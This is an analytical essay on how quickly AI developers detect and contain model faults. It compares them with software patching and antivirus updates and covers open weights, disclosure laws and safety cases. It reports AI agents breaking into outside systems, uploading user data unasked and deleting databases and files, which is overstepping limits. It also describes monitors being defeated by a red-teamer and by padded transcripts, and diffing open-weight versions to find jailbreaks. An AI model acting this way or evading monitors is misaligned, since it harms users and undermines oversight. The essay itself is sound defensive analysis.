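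The attack also led to a political dispute. *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI* (Perrigo, 2026) describes an open letter urging the US government not to ban open weights. Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta signed it, and OpenAI and Google signed later, but Anthropic did not. For a small model whose worst fault is a false answer, the benefits of open weights probably outweigh the inability to recall them. This is harder to argue for a model that can carry out a serious cyberattack, because one owner who refuses a correction can harm many other people.

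### The gap between open and served models

Open models currently trail the best closed models by roughly four to seven months. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports an average gap of four months on its combined measure of ability, as of May 2026, and six to seven months in cybersecurity, as of October. According to Epoch AI, the gap on the combined measure was about as large as the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. UK AISI's tests in July found a gap of four to seven months in cybersecurity.

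It is less clear whether the gap is closing. AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025, so by its tests the open models were catching up. Epoch's overall estimate rose slightly, from about three months in October 2025 to four. Estimates also depend on the test used. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found a gap of four to six months on public ones but eight to ten on private ones. Developers can train on public questions, deliberately or by accident, so public scores may make open models look better than they are. All these estimates leave out the stronger models that leading developers have not released.

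If the gap stays at this size, a dangerous ability that a developer can filter or withdraw today may appear in about half a year in copies that nobody can correct. AISI cautions that its results do not predict whether open models will match the large jumps in hacking ability it saw in two served models in April 2026. But open models can already do some of this work. According to Stokel-Walker, Anthropic found in September that GLM-5.3 wrote working exploits for known browser flaws in 12% of attempts.

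Theft would remove the delay, because a thief who copied the weights of a served model would have the current version, without the filters and monitors its developer runs beside it. Companies can cancel a stolen password, as Hugging Face did after the July attack, but they can't cancel stolen weights. The developer could still correct its own service, but that would not fix the stolen copy.

Theft of a model's weights would in some respects be worse than an open release. The developer might not know that the theft had happened or who held the copy, and independent researchers could not examine it unless the thief published it. If the thief did publish it, the developer would face the same mirrored copies and modified versions as any open-weight developer, but for a model it had not prepared for release.

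## Comparison with software patching and antivirus updates

Ordinary software has a milder version of the problem with open weights. When a company finds a mistake in its program, it publishes a patch and then waits for the owners of perhaps millions of computers to install it. For years, security companies have measured how long this takes, which gives a baseline for judging AI developers. Antivirus companies distribute their updates much faster, and their methods resemble the filters that AI developers run alongside their models.

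### How a patch reaches users

A security flaw usually goes through five stages:

- Discovery: Somebody finds the flaw, often long after the program came out. Heartbleed, a flaw in the encryption software OpenSSL, had been in released versions for two years when researchers found it in 2014.
- Private report: An honest finder tells the vendor (the company or volunteers who make the program) and nobody else.
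- Patch: The vendor's engineers find the faulty code, correct it and test the result.
- Publication: The vendor or the finder publishes the details, usually with a number from the public CVE catalog, so that everyone can refer to the same flaw.
- Installation: Each owner installs the patch, or doesn't.

Keeping a flaw secret before publication prevents attackers from learning about it but also lets the vendor delay fixing it, so those who find flaws set a deadline. Anthropic describes the usual convention as publication 90 days after discovery, or around 45 days after a patch if the vendor finishes early. Starting in 2021, Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, gave vendors up to 90 days to produce a patch. If the vendor met that deadline, users had another 30 days to install the patch before publication.

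The last stage can involve several companies. Willis (2025), writing for Project Zero, describes an "upstream patch gap", in which one vendor has a fix but the companies that build on its product have not yet included it in theirs. For example, a chip maker may correct a driver, but the phone's owner must wait for the phone's manufacturer to release the fix. AI has the same gap when a business keeps using an old named version of a model in its software, or when nobody updates a fine-tuned copy of open weights.

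### How long patching takes

The best figures concern flaws that attackers are already using. CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, keeps a public list of these, and companies have every reason to fix them first. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) found that organizations had fully fixed only 26% of them in 2025. Mandiant, Google's incident-response firm, estimates how soon attacks begin. Both sets of figures have worsened:

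| Measure | Previous year | Latest year (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Listed flaws that organizations fully fixed | 38% | 26% |
| Median time to a full fix | 32 days | 43 days |
| Cases still open 28 days after listing | 27% | 35% |
| Average time from patch to first attack | −1 day | −7 days |

The third row comes from the security company Qualys, which supplied Verizon with more than a billion records. A case here is one flaw on one system. *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026) reports that about 9% of cases, or 47 million, have no near-term prospect of a fix. This is the closest available figure for flaws that nobody ever patches.

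Abbasi also gives a median of nine days from detecting a case to closing it, which seems to contradict Verizon's 43. The figures probably differ because Qualys counts single cases, while Verizon counts a flaw as fixed only when the organization has dealt with every case of it. Suppose an organization has 20 affected machines, each with the same chance of getting the patch on any given day and a median wait of nine days. The median wait for the last machine is then about 44 days, and an attacker needs only one unpatched machine.

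Companies closed more cases than in any earlier year, but the number of cases linked to CISA's list grew from 68.7 million to 527.3 million in four years. Abbasi concludes that people have reached the limit of what they can patch by hand and that patching must be automated. Qualys sells tools for this, so it has an interest in the conclusion, though its data do support the claim that manual patching has reached its limit.

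The negative numbers in the last row mean that, on average, attacks began before a patch existed. In 2018, they began an average of 63 days after the patch, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. The average covers only flaws that attackers used, and a few early attacks can lower it a lot, so a negative average doesn't mean that attackers use most flaws before a patch exists.

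### What AI changed in 2026

Verizon's 2025 patching data, from some 13,000 organizations, predate the surge in AI-assisted discovery of flaws, according to Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026), so AI is not the reason for the poor figures. AI has since made finding flaws much faster. Constantin (2026), in *Hackers' AI agents found a zero-day in 11 minutes, Amazon says*, reports that criminals' agents found a zero-day, a flaw with no patch yet, in 11 minutes. Silvanovich (2026), in *Policy and Disclosure*, writes that Project Zero now finds several flaws a week in programs where it used to find a few a year.

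Repair has not kept up with discovery. In April 2026 Anthropic started Project Glasswing, in which its Claude Mythos Preview model searches for flaws in other people's software. Openwall (2026), which hosts a security mailing list, quoted a dashboard showing that by May 22 Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws to 281 open-source projects and knew of patches for 97 of the flaws, about 6%. Maintainers had patched a somewhat larger share of the most serious flaws, 75 of 530, taking two weeks on average. Resilient Cyber reports that some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down.

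The two-week average overstates the maintainers' speed, because it covers only the 14% of serious flaws that they had already patched. The others could take months. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, found it suspicious that so few flaws had patches and criticized Anthropic for withholding the details. But many of the reports were only weeks old in May, so a low share was to be expected. VulnCheck, which sells data on software flaws, later counted ten that had passed Anthropic's own 90-day deadline without publication, with 168 more due in the following month. Those missed deadlines are harder to excuse, since a deadline puts no pressure on vendors if the finder doesn't keep to it.

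AI also helps attackers after a patch comes out. They have always been able to compare the old and new code to see what changed, but this took skill and time. Silvanovich now considers it reasonable, though imperfect, to assume that it takes no time. On that assumption, waiting 30 days to publish a flaw's details while users install the patch protects nobody, and Project Zero dropped the wait on November 13, 2026. Project Zero's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* sets a single limit, after which the team publishes the details whether or not a patch exists. The limit is 90 days now, 60 from February 2027 and 30 from January 2028, or seven days if attackers are already using the flaw. Three days later, Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) set limits of 30 days for serious flaws and 45 for the rest.

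The US government has also shortened its deadlines for installing patches. On June 10, CISA (2026) issued a directive that ranks flaws by whether the system is exposed to the internet, whether attackers already use the flaw, whether they can automate the attack, and how much control it gives them. Agencies have three days to deal with a flaw that meets all four criteria, and CyberScoop reports that they must also check whether somebody has already broken in. Satter (2026), in *US shortens cyber fix window to three days as AI threats rise*, reports deadlines of two weeks for many other flaws and up to two months for the least serious. CISA has set similarly short deadlines since, including one that DiMolfetta (2026) reported on October 27, two days before it expired, in *CISA gives federal agencies until Thursday to address exploited PHP flaws*.

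The risk that a fix will reveal the fault depends on who holds the weights. If the developer hosts the model, attackers can't compare the old and new weights, and they can't use the old version once the developer has replaced it everywhere. If the weights are open, attackers can run both versions, find requests that only the new one refuses, and use them on the old one. A corrected release may therefore increase the risk to people who keep running the old version.

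### How antivirus updates work

Antivirus programs compare the files on a computer with signatures, which are descriptions of known malware. To write a signature, the antivirus company first needs a sample of the malware, which may come from a customer's computer, a decoy machine set up to attract attacks, or another security company. Automated systems, sometimes with an analyst's help, run the sample in an isolated environment and look for something that identifies it.

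The simplest signature is a hash, a short fingerprint calculated from the whole file. It almost never matches a harmless file, but an attacker can evade it by changing one character of the malware. A signature based on code shared by a family of malware catches more variants but has a higher risk of false alarms. The company therefore tests new signatures on a large collection of clean files before releasing them. Customers' programs then download them automatically, typically several times a day.

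Cloud lookups are faster still. When the antivirus program finds a file it doesn't recognize, it sends the file's hash or other details to the company's servers and waits for an answer. Microsoft's Defender, for example, can hold a suspicious file for ten seconds by default while it waits. Once the company has added a file to its database, every connected customer is protected from the next lookup onwards without installing anything.

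Antivirus companies take longer to recognize new malware than to distribute an update against it. In 2014 the security company Lastline published a year of tests in which dozens of antivirus programs scanned newly discovered malware. On the first day, 51% of the programs detected a typical new sample, and after two weeks only 61% did. When no program caught a sample on the first day, it took an average of two days for one to detect it. These figures are old, and Lastline sold a rival kind of product. The test also probably left out some protections that work only on a customer's computer. But the results show that detection lagged by days or weeks when the industry could already distribute an update within hours.

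### Signatures and filters

A developer that updates a filter with the rapid-response method follows nearly the same steps as an antivirus company. A language model writes variants of an observed attack to help the filter catch related attacks, much as a family signature helps antivirus software catch related malware.

Filters and signatures are also both weak against attacks or faults unlike any the company has seen. In *M-Trends 2026*, Mandiant's yearly review, Kutscher (2026) warns that fixed descriptions of known threats are no longer enough because attackers change their tools and servers so quickly. He advises companies to look for abnormal behavior instead.

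However, new malware often uses old techniques. Verizon examined attackers' use of AI to write malware and found that, in the median case, 55 existing examples already did the same thing. Less than 2.5% of cases involved a rare technique. This fits with Kutscher's advice, because a hash will miss new code that uses an old technique, but a rule about behavior may still catch it. Rules about behavior may help AI developers in the same way. A model could wrongly delete files with many different commands, and a check on what each command would delete could stop most of them. But nobody has published comparable figures on how often misbehavior by models is truly new.

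A malware sample is easier to work with than a model's mistake. The file stays the same, so an antivirus company can scan it again to confirm that the new signature catches it. A model may not repeat its mistake when given the same request, and whether the response is a mistake can depend on the user.

### The CrowdStrike failure

Fast distribution also spreads faulty updates quickly. CrowdStrike sells a security program, Falcon, that runs in the core of Windows, where an error can crash the whole computer. At 04:09 UTC on July 19, 2024, the company sent out a small file for detecting a new attack technique. The file relied on 21 input values, but Falcon supplied only 20, and Windows crashed when Falcon tried to read the missing one. Earlier tests had not revealed the mismatch because they accepted anything in the last position, and an automatic checker approved the file because of its own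 bug.

CrowdStrike withdrew the file at 05:27, 78 minutes after releasing it. Microsoft estimated that about 8.5 million computers had crashed by then. Many crashed again each time they started, before they could download the correction, so staff had to delete the file on each machine in person. It took about ten days to get 99% of CrowdStrike customers' Windows machines back online. Airlines canceled thousands of flights, and the insurer Parametrix estimated the largest US companies' direct losses at $5.4 billion.

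CrowdStrike had been more careful with new versions of the program itself, which customers could choose to delay installing. The detection files went to everyone at once because they counted as data and were meant to arrive quickly. If the faulty file had gone to only 1% of machines for the first hour, about 85,000 computers would have crashed instead of 8.5 million. CrowdStrike later introduced staged releases for these files.

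A trial release costs time, and the threat does harm meanwhile. Suppose an update has a probability q of doing damage B if everyone gets it at once, and each hour of delay costs h. A trial of d hours that reliably catches bad updates is worthwhile if

q·B > h·d

If a bad update would cause $5.4 billion in damage and the chance of one is one in 10,000, the expected damage per update is $540,000. A one-hour trial would be worthwhile unless the delay cost more than that, which it might during a large attack.

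Changing a system prompt or filter setting can also make a product worse, even though it may look like a mere data update. Prompt changes weakened Claude Code and the Codex reviewer in 2026. Unlike CrowdStrike, the developer of a served model can withdraw a bad change from its own servers without visiting anyone's computer. This is a big advantage, but a smaller one for an agent that works on the customer's machine.

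### Where AI models are ahead and where they are behind

| | Served models | Open-weight models | Software patches | Antivirus signatures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Days for common faults, months for rare ones | Depends on reports from users and researchers | Sometimes years after release, but now much faster with AI | Hours for familiar malware, days or weeks for new kinds |
| Repair | Minutes for a setting, hours to days for a filter, days to months for weights | Retraining takes as long as for a served model | Days to months, with 90 days as the usual limit | Minutes to hours, mostly automatic |
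| Distribution | Minutes to about a day, except for old named versions | No definite end | Median of 43 days to a full fix, with a long tail | Several times a day, or seconds by cloud lookup |
| Proof of repair | Statistical tests | Statistical tests, for each modified copy | A test that reproduces the flaw, and review of the code | The signature catches the sample, but perhaps not its variants |

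Fixes are easiest to distribute when the developer runs the model on its own servers. Such a developer is in much the same position as an antivirus company with cloud lookups. The GPT-4o rollback took about a day, while organizations took a median of 43 days to fix software flaws that criminals were exploiting.

AI developers seem to detect misbehavior about as quickly as organizations detect network intrusions. In 2025, intruders stayed in computer networks for a median of 14 days before anyone noticed them, according to Kutscher, and for 122 days in cases of espionage and of North Koreans working undercover as IT staff. OpenAI's 68 days in the Hugging Face incident and Anthropic's 12 to 16 weeks for the earliest of its first three break-ins both fall within that range. Victims of ordinary intrusions noticed the problem themselves only 52% of the time. AI developers should be able to do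 better, because intruders often hide in network devices that keep few records, whereas a developer usually has a transcript of what its agents did in its own tests.

AI models compare worst with conventional software when it comes to repair. If a program reserves space for 64 characters and doesn't check the length of what a user types, an engineer can find the missing check, add one line, and test the program with 65 characters. The test fails on the old code and passes on the new code every time. Other engineers can read the line and see why it works. When a model deletes the wrong folder, there is no single line to fix, because the tendency is spread over billions of weights. Developers can retrain the model, but testers can only estimate how much less likely the mistake has become.

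Software patches can fail too. In July 2025, attackers got around Microsoft's first patches for its SharePoint program within about two weeks, and the company had to issue new ones. A test that confirms one mistake is fixed won't necessarily detect another elsewhere in the program. But the engineers who wrote the new SharePoint patches could study the code to see what the first ones had missed, while developers who retrain a model a second time mostly have to guess from its behavior what the first retraining missed.

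The most reliable fixes for model faults are therefore often ordinary software, such as Codex's check on deletion commands, which engineers can test like any other code.

Software patching is also better documented than the correction of AI models. A flaw with a CVE number has a publication date, and companies like Qualys can scan machines to see who has fixed it. Faults in AI models usually get no CVE number. OpenAI, for example, excludes jailbreaks, invented facts and ways around its policies from its rules for assigning CVEs, and handles them through separate channels. Some separation makes sense, since a model's tendency is hard to list the way a bug is. But without such records, nobody can calculate a median repair time for AI models, so comparisons rely on the few cases that developers chose to describe or outsiders uncovered.

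### Deadlines for reporting and for repair

Lawmakers have begun to set time limits for AI incidents. Nearly all of them concern reporting rather than repair.

| Rule | When the clock starts | Time limit | Who gets the report | Deadline for repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | The developer discovers a critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The state's emergency office, or a suitable authority in the 24-hour case | None |
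| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | The developer establishes, or has good reason to believe, that an incident occurred | 72 hours | The state | None |
| EU AI Act, most capable general-purpose models | The developer learns of a serious incident | "Without undue delay" | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | None in days, but the report must cover possible corrections |
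| EU AI Act, high-risk systems, from December 2027 at the earliest | The provider becomes aware of a serious incident | 15 days, with 10 for a death and 2 for the most widespread harm | National authorities | Immediate correction of a system that breaks the rules |
| EU code of practice | The developer becomes aware | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | The AI Office and national authorities | None |
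| OpenAI's voluntary framework | Apparently once staff have classified the case | 6 or 12 business days, with no fixed limit for complex cases | The public | None |

The laws also don't cover the misbehavior in most of the cases above. Under SB 53, a loss of control over a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model's deception of its developer counts only if it occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and materially raises the risk of a catastrophe. GPT-4o's flattery and GPT-5.6 Sol's deletion of files would both fall far short of these thresholds.

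The EU code has a similar gap. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* lists the code's reporting deadlines as five days for a serious cybersecurity breach and 15 for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. OpenAI has signed the code, but thousands of posts by its agents on a disused wiki don't fit clearly into either category.

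OpenAI's framework, published on September 16, 2026, is meant for such cases. Any employee may flag a case, and staff then assign it to one of three tracks. *OpenAI discloses six new AI safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reports that a case ready for disclosure should become public within six business days, and one that needs a minor investigation within 12. Larger investigations take longer. Employees who disagree with a decision to keep a case private can appeal to senior leaders.

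OpenAI released accounts of six incidents at the same time. In one, models had uploaded a user's data to public websites without asking, and the earliest instance dated from October 2025, about 11 months before the release. Wheatley (2026), in *OpenAI unveils new framework for reporting 'AI misalignment'*, notes that the systems involved in all six incidents were still under development. The framework should shorten such delays, but its slowest track will generally apply to complex cases involving third parties. The wiki posts and the attack on Hugging Face both involved third parties, so the six-day and 12-day limits might not have applied to the two incidents that did most to prompt them.

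Telling the public is a stronger commitment than telling an authority in confidence, and for much misbehavior it is also more useful. A software flaw generally does no harm until an attacker learns of it, so a period of secrecy can protect users. But a model that deletes files can do harm without an attacker, so its users are safer if they know about the problem. They can make backups or withdraw the model's permissions while the developer works on a fix. The case for delaying disclosure is stronger for jailbreaks, which are more like software flaws because someone has to exploit them.

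None of these rules gives a developer a fixed number of days to correct a model. In its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which describes how the company meets its duties under California and EU law, OpenAI promises to contain incidents and then address their root causes. The framework mentions deadlines only for reports to the authorities. In individual cases, though, the EU's AI Act lets the European Commission order a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model.

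A deadline for full repair would be hard to enforce while nobody can prove that a fault is gone. A deadline for containment would be more practical. CISA's three-day rule comes close to one, because an agency can comply by disabling the vulnerable system or taking it off the internet. Similarly, the developer of a served model could switch off a tool or withdraw the model, even without knowing how to fix the weights.

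## What response time a safety case should assume

Without a legal deadline for containing a misbehaving model, a developer has to choose what response time to assume in its safety case. Safety cases are documents in which a developer lays out its reasoning and evidence for believing that the risk from a system is acceptably low in a particular use. Companies in nuclear power, aviation and autonomous vehicles already write them, according to *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024).

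Only some safety cases need to assume a response time. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, describes two kinds of safety case for misuse. In an inability case, the developer argues that the model can't do the dangerous thing. Once the model can do it, the developer needs a control case, which argues that filters, monitors and other measures keep the risk tolerable. These measures can fail after release, so a control case also depends on how soon the developer would notice a failure and respond.

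### A worked example

Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, wrote out a control case for an imaginary developer. The danger is that novices, with little expertise and less than $30,000, might use an AI assistant to cause large-scale harm. The developer wants to show that the assistant does not raise the expected harm above a threshold. It makes three main claims:

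- The assistant could cause that much harm in only one way, by helping novices along a particular route.
- If the safeguards stay in place and the developer follows its own policies, the risk from that route will stay below the threshold.
- The safeguards will stay in place and keep working for as long as people use the assistant.

To support the second claim, the developer pays testers to get past the safeguards and records how long they need to get answers to a set of harmful requests. It then converts this time into expected harm. Write a for the number of attempts that novices make in a year, D for the damage from a successful one, f(t) for the distribution of the time they are willing to spend, and p(t) for the chance of success after time t. The yearly risk is

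R = a · D · ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

The developer estimates R for a world with the assistant and one without it. The difference is the harm the assistant adds despite its safeguards.

Safeguards reduce that harm by costing attackers time. Suppose a novice needs r answers, could use Q of them a day, and loses E(r) days to evading the safeguards. Then

p(r/Q + E(r)) with safeguards = p(r/Q) without safeguards

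For example, a novice who needs 50 answers and can use two a day would take 25 days with an unprotected model. If evading the safeguards takes another 40 days, the novice needs 65 days to reach the same chance of success, and many would give up before then.

E(r) depends on how quickly the developer fixes jailbreaks. The imaginary company retrains its model and filters on newly found jailbreaks every 24 hours. Its experts judge that a novice can't benefit from more than three answers a day, so a jailbreak that lasts one day yields about three useful answers. Real updates can take longer: Anthropic's 2025 plan allowed one to ten days for adjusting an existing filter. A jailbreak that lasted ten days would yield about 30 useful answers. Anthropic thinks a novice would need dozens of answers to make a biological weapon, so that one jailbreak could supply a large part of them.

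The developer also promises to correct the deployment within one month of seeing the risk rise toward the threshold. To check whether a month is short enough, Clymer and colleagues simulated the worst case, in which a universal jailbreak appears and the safeguards suddenly stop working. Novices start their projects at random times, so some are already halfway through when this happens. With the example settings, the risk took three months to cross the threshold, so the developer would have time to repair the safeguards, or to restrict access if it could not.

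Clymer and colleagues call the developer's promised month arbitrary, and the three months come from a toy model, so neither number is evidence about a real product. The useful part of the method is comparing them. But the month starts when the developer identifies the rising risk, while the three months start when the jailbreak appears, so the comparison works only if the developer notices within about two months. OpenAI and Anthropic have both taken longer than that to recognize serious misbehavior by their agents.

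The third claim has also failed in practice. Clymer and colleagues based it on the developer's commitments and the judgment that outsiders were unlikely to remove the safeguards, but a developer can remove them by accident. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company's filters did not run on its human feedback platforms from May 2025 to April 2026. About 50,000 people had access. A setting meant for internal use had turned off both blocking and logging, so nobody could find suspicious exchanges without going back to the raw transcripts.

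When Anthropic reviewed the earlier transcripts, Claude Sonnet 5 flagged 1,197 as high risk. All but 62 came from Anthropic's own teams or from deliberate attempts to test the safeguards. This is reassuring about what happened, but Anthropic acknowledged that a malicious person could probably have got a job with one of its vendors during that time.

### How Anthropic's risk reports use monitoring and response

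Anthropic has published similar arguments about its real models. The first, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), dealt with sabotage, in which a model's own actions contribute to a later catastrophe. It concluded that the risk from Claude Opus 4 was very low but not negligible. For each route to catastrophe, the report considered the model's limited abilities, its apparent lack of dangerous goals, Anthropic's ability to detect and respond to misbehavior, and anything specific to that route.

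Detection and response was therefore one of several supports, and Anthropic (2025) called its monitoring and security "incomplete but nontrivial". Its description of how staff respond gives priorities but no response times. Staff were less likely to investigate rare failures with no clear path to catastrophe. This is a sensible use of limited staff, but early signs of sabotage might look exactly like such failures. Anthropic also estimated that a monitor able to intervene while the model was working could cut the risk more than tenfold.

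The pilot's lead author acknowledged these limits in a talk, *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*. He said that no leading developer had all the infrastructure for a really compelling control argument, and that the trade-offs around privacy, infrastructure and response time were "still fairly rough".

For misuse, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) relies on response time more directly. Anthropic repeated its 2025 estimate that effective universal jailbreaks would be publicly available on at most one day in every five to ten. It knew of no such public jailbreak since launching its upgraded filters in May 2025, which supports the estimate. However, the jailbreaks that its bug bounty and outside testers found privately took longer to fix than it had hoped.

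The February report also shows how quickly the basis of a safety case can change. In May 2025 Anthropic listed powerful monitors that reread past conversations among its safeguards against jailbreaks. By February it had stopped prioritizing them because their results were not actionable enough. It also wrote that it would treat any period with its output filters down as somewhat worse than an available jailbreak, and that it expected such periods to be rare. By then the filters had been off for contractors for about nine months.

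By April 2026 Anthropic was monitoring much of its staff's use of agents. In its risk update on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic counted after-the-fact monitoring as a safeguard mainly against actions that it would probably detect and whose consequences staff could reverse. This restriction is right, but the monitoring did not cover reinforcement learning or most evaluations, and Claude's four break-ins into outside systems all happened in evaluations. Anthropic was able to find the break-ins months later because it kept logs of most evaluations.

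The August edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) makes separate claims about reversible and irreversible threats. Anthropic calls catastrophic harm from these threats "likely to be mitigated" for use inside the company, but only "somewhat likely" to be mitigated for outside use, where it considers such harm less likely to arise in the first place. According to Constantin, Anthropic also raised its overall estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from very low to low.

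Developers' general safety frameworks are less specific. OpenAI's has no deadline for containment. Anthropic expects to publish new risk reports every three to six months under its Responsible Scaling Policy, so a claim about response time could be wrong for months before the next report corrects it.

### How long a system is exposed

If an open fault causes λ harmful events a day and stays open for T days, the expected number of harmful events before containment is

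λ · T

If k faults appear in a year and each stays open for T days, the system is exposed for about this share of the year:

kT / 365

Twelve faults of five days each add up to 60 days, or 16% of the year. Now suppose that one fault in ten stays hidden for 70 days, which is close to the 68 days OpenAI took in the Hugging Face incident. The average window becomes

0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 70 = 11.5 days

and the system is exposed for 138 days, or 38% of the year. The median fault still lasts five days, so a developer that published only its typical response time would report no change.

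| Twelve faults a year | Average window | Share of the year exposed |
|---|---|---|
| All last 5 days | 5 days | 16% |
| One in ten lasts 70 days, the rest 5 | 11.5 days | 38% |
| One in ten lasts 70 days, the rest 2.5 | 9.25 days | 30% |
| One in ten lasts 35 days, the rest 5 | 8 days | 26% |
| One in ten lasts 70 days, the rest no time at all | 7 days | 23% |

The hidden faults account for 61% of the exposure. Even if the developer fixed every ordinary fault instantly, the system would be exposed for longer than if it had no hidden faults and each ordinary fault took five days to fix.

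The formula double-counts days when faults overlap. If faults appear at random, the share of the year with at least one open fault is 1 − e^(−kT/365), which gives 15% instead of 16% and 31% instead of 38%. The correction is small enough to ignore for a rough estimate, unless faults are frequent or long-lasting.

Anthropic's estimate of one day in five to ten is 10–20% of the year. Twelve five-day faults would fit within that range, but the version with hidden faults would not. The estimate covers only publicly known jailbreaks, which are the easiest for a developer to notice. Private jailbreaks add further exposure, but only to the people who know about them.

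### Containment before irreversible harm

Adding up exposed days works well for harm that accumulates gradually, such as flattery or wrong answers. If the harm is irreversible, the developer also needs to know whether containment would come first. Write L for the time from the first misbehavior to irreversible harm. Response prevents that harm only if

T < L

Here T is the whole exposure window, not just the repair time. The credit a safety case gives for response should be the probability that T is shorter than L.

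The value of faster repairs depends on how long the harm takes to develop. In the mix of faults above, 90% last five days and 10% last 70. If the harm takes 90 days to develop, the developer contains every fault in time. If it takes 30 days, the developer contains 90% of them, and shortening ordinary repairs from five days to one makes no difference. If it takes three days, the developer contains none, but the same faster repairs would let it contain 90%.

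In real cases, L has ranged from seconds to weeks. The agent that deleted PocketOS's database took nine seconds. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face 46 days after they first reached the internet. A novice's biological weapons project might take months, but L could be an hour if an attacker got a complete plan in a single session.

Developers can also make L longer, which is sometimes easier than making T shorter. If a hosting company keeps deleted databases for 30 days, it has a month to notice a wrongful deletion. A limit on how many files an agent may delete in an hour would also lengthen L. Neither measure works against leaked secrets, because nobody can retrieve information that others have copied.

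### Separate figures for different faults

A single response time for all faults would be misleading, because some faults are far easier to notice than others, and developers cannot contain faults in models whose weights they have released.

| Kind of fault | Windows in known incidents | What to assume | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible faults in public products | Under a day to 34 days, typically about a week | Five weeks | Eleven faults at three companies |
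| Covert or rare faults in agents, without live blocking | Four weeks to eight months | Eight months | Five discoveries at two companies |
| Covert or rare faults in agents, with live blocking | Almost none if the monitor recognizes the fault | No delay for the share that the monitor catches in tests, eight months for the rest | Mostly developers' own tests |
| Faults in open weights | No definite end | No credit for response | The developer does not control the copies |

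The eleven visible faults include GPT-4o's flattery, Grok's bad prompts and the problems with Claude Code. The best-known, GPT-4o's flattery, lasted about five days, but Claude's misrouted requests lasted 30 and Claude Code's reduced reasoning lasted 34, so five weeks is a safer assumption than five days. Some of these durations are estimates, and the list excludes OpenAI's goblin problem, which lasted much longer but did little harm. It also includes only faults that someone chose to explain publicly, so the true maximum may be higher.

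The figure for covert faults has even weaker support. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the same partner built all four of the tests in which Claude broke into outside systems, and a misconfiguration connected them to the internet. They are closer to one independent case than to four. The agents also had fewer safeguards than a public product, so eight months may be too pessimistic for one. It may also be too optimistic, because the sample can't include faults that are still undiscovered. The five cases support the claim that detection can take months, but are not enough to set a precise percentile.

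If live blocking stops 90% of faults at once and the other 10% last eight months, or about 240 days, the average fault still lasts about 24 days. The 90% should refer to kinds of fault rather than transcripts, because a model can repeat a trick indefinitely if the monitor never detects it.

A METR staff member spent three weeks attacking the monitors Anthropic uses internally, which read transcripts afterwards and do not block actions. The newer version of the monitors withstood roughly three-quarters of the medium-effort attack strategies but caught almost none of the attacks that used the best one. Anthropic thinks its models are unlikely to discover such weaknesses without help. This is plausible for the models it tested, but a safety case for a more capable model would have to show that this is still true.

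For open weights, the developer needs a safety argument that does not depend on response. It could show that the model lacks the dangerous ability even after further training, or that society can withstand the harm. Clymer and colleagues mention the second approach but leave it outside their example. A served model would need the same kind of argument if someone stole its weights. Anthropic says its security would make theft difficult for most attackers, but it excludes sophisticated insiders and state-backed attackers from that claim. A control case that relies on response therefore needs a separate estimate of the risk of theft.

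### Evidence for the assumed time

A safety case should use an upper percentile of the measured time from first misbehavior to containment, not the best repair time. But a high percentile takes many measurements to establish. With n independent measurements, the chance that the slowest one is at least as long as the true 90th percentile is

1 − 0.9ⁿ

With five measurements, the chance is only 41%. A developer needs 29 to reach 95%. No developer has published 29 comparable incidents, and waiting for that many would allow a lot of harm, so drills are a better source of measurements.

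In a drill, staff plant a known fault and measure how long the organization takes to detect and contain it. Anthropic has tried part of such a drill on its monitoring of internal use. The first stage of that monitoring flags transcripts, and the second discards about 95% of the flags and summarizes the most worrying cases for researchers. Staff inserted five transcripts from an internal exercise into one day's traffic, and the second stage forwarded four of them.

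Four out of five is encouraging, but with so few cases the true rate could be from about 28% to 99%. The test also measured only whether a transcript would reach a researcher, not how long it would take someone to stop the model. Outside the test, Claude Mythos Preview twice deleted large numbers of computing jobs by mistake. The first stage flagged both incidents, but neither reached a researcher through the pipeline. Anthropic thinks this was because the second stage was focused on more dangerous kinds of behavior.

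A full drill would run until someone contained the fault. Staff could plant a harmless imitation of a wrongful deletion in an agent's records without telling the people on duty, then time the flag, the page, the decision and the pause separately. Clymer and colleagues recommend that developers practice their response before release. To get more measurements from each real discovery, they also suggest that when a tester finds a jailbreak, the developer make variations of it, give them to several testers, and see how well the daily updates cope with each one.

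A developer running two drills a month would need more than a year to complete 29. It could automate the detection part and run that much more often, keeping full drills for the human decisions. The planted faults should differ in kind and length, because monitors can do much worse on long tasks. On one difficult set of tests, Anthropic's monitor caught 87% of bad transcripts. This fell to 63% when staff put 200,000 tokens of harmless material before the bad part, and to 32% when they added another 200,000 after it. Anthropic considers the last figure less realistic because its monitors normally check a long transcript many times as it grows.

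Drills are likely to underestimate the response time for a fault nobody anticipated. Staff can plant only faults they have thought of, and people who know that drills are happening may be more alert than usual. A developer could reduce this bias by having outsiders design some of the faults.

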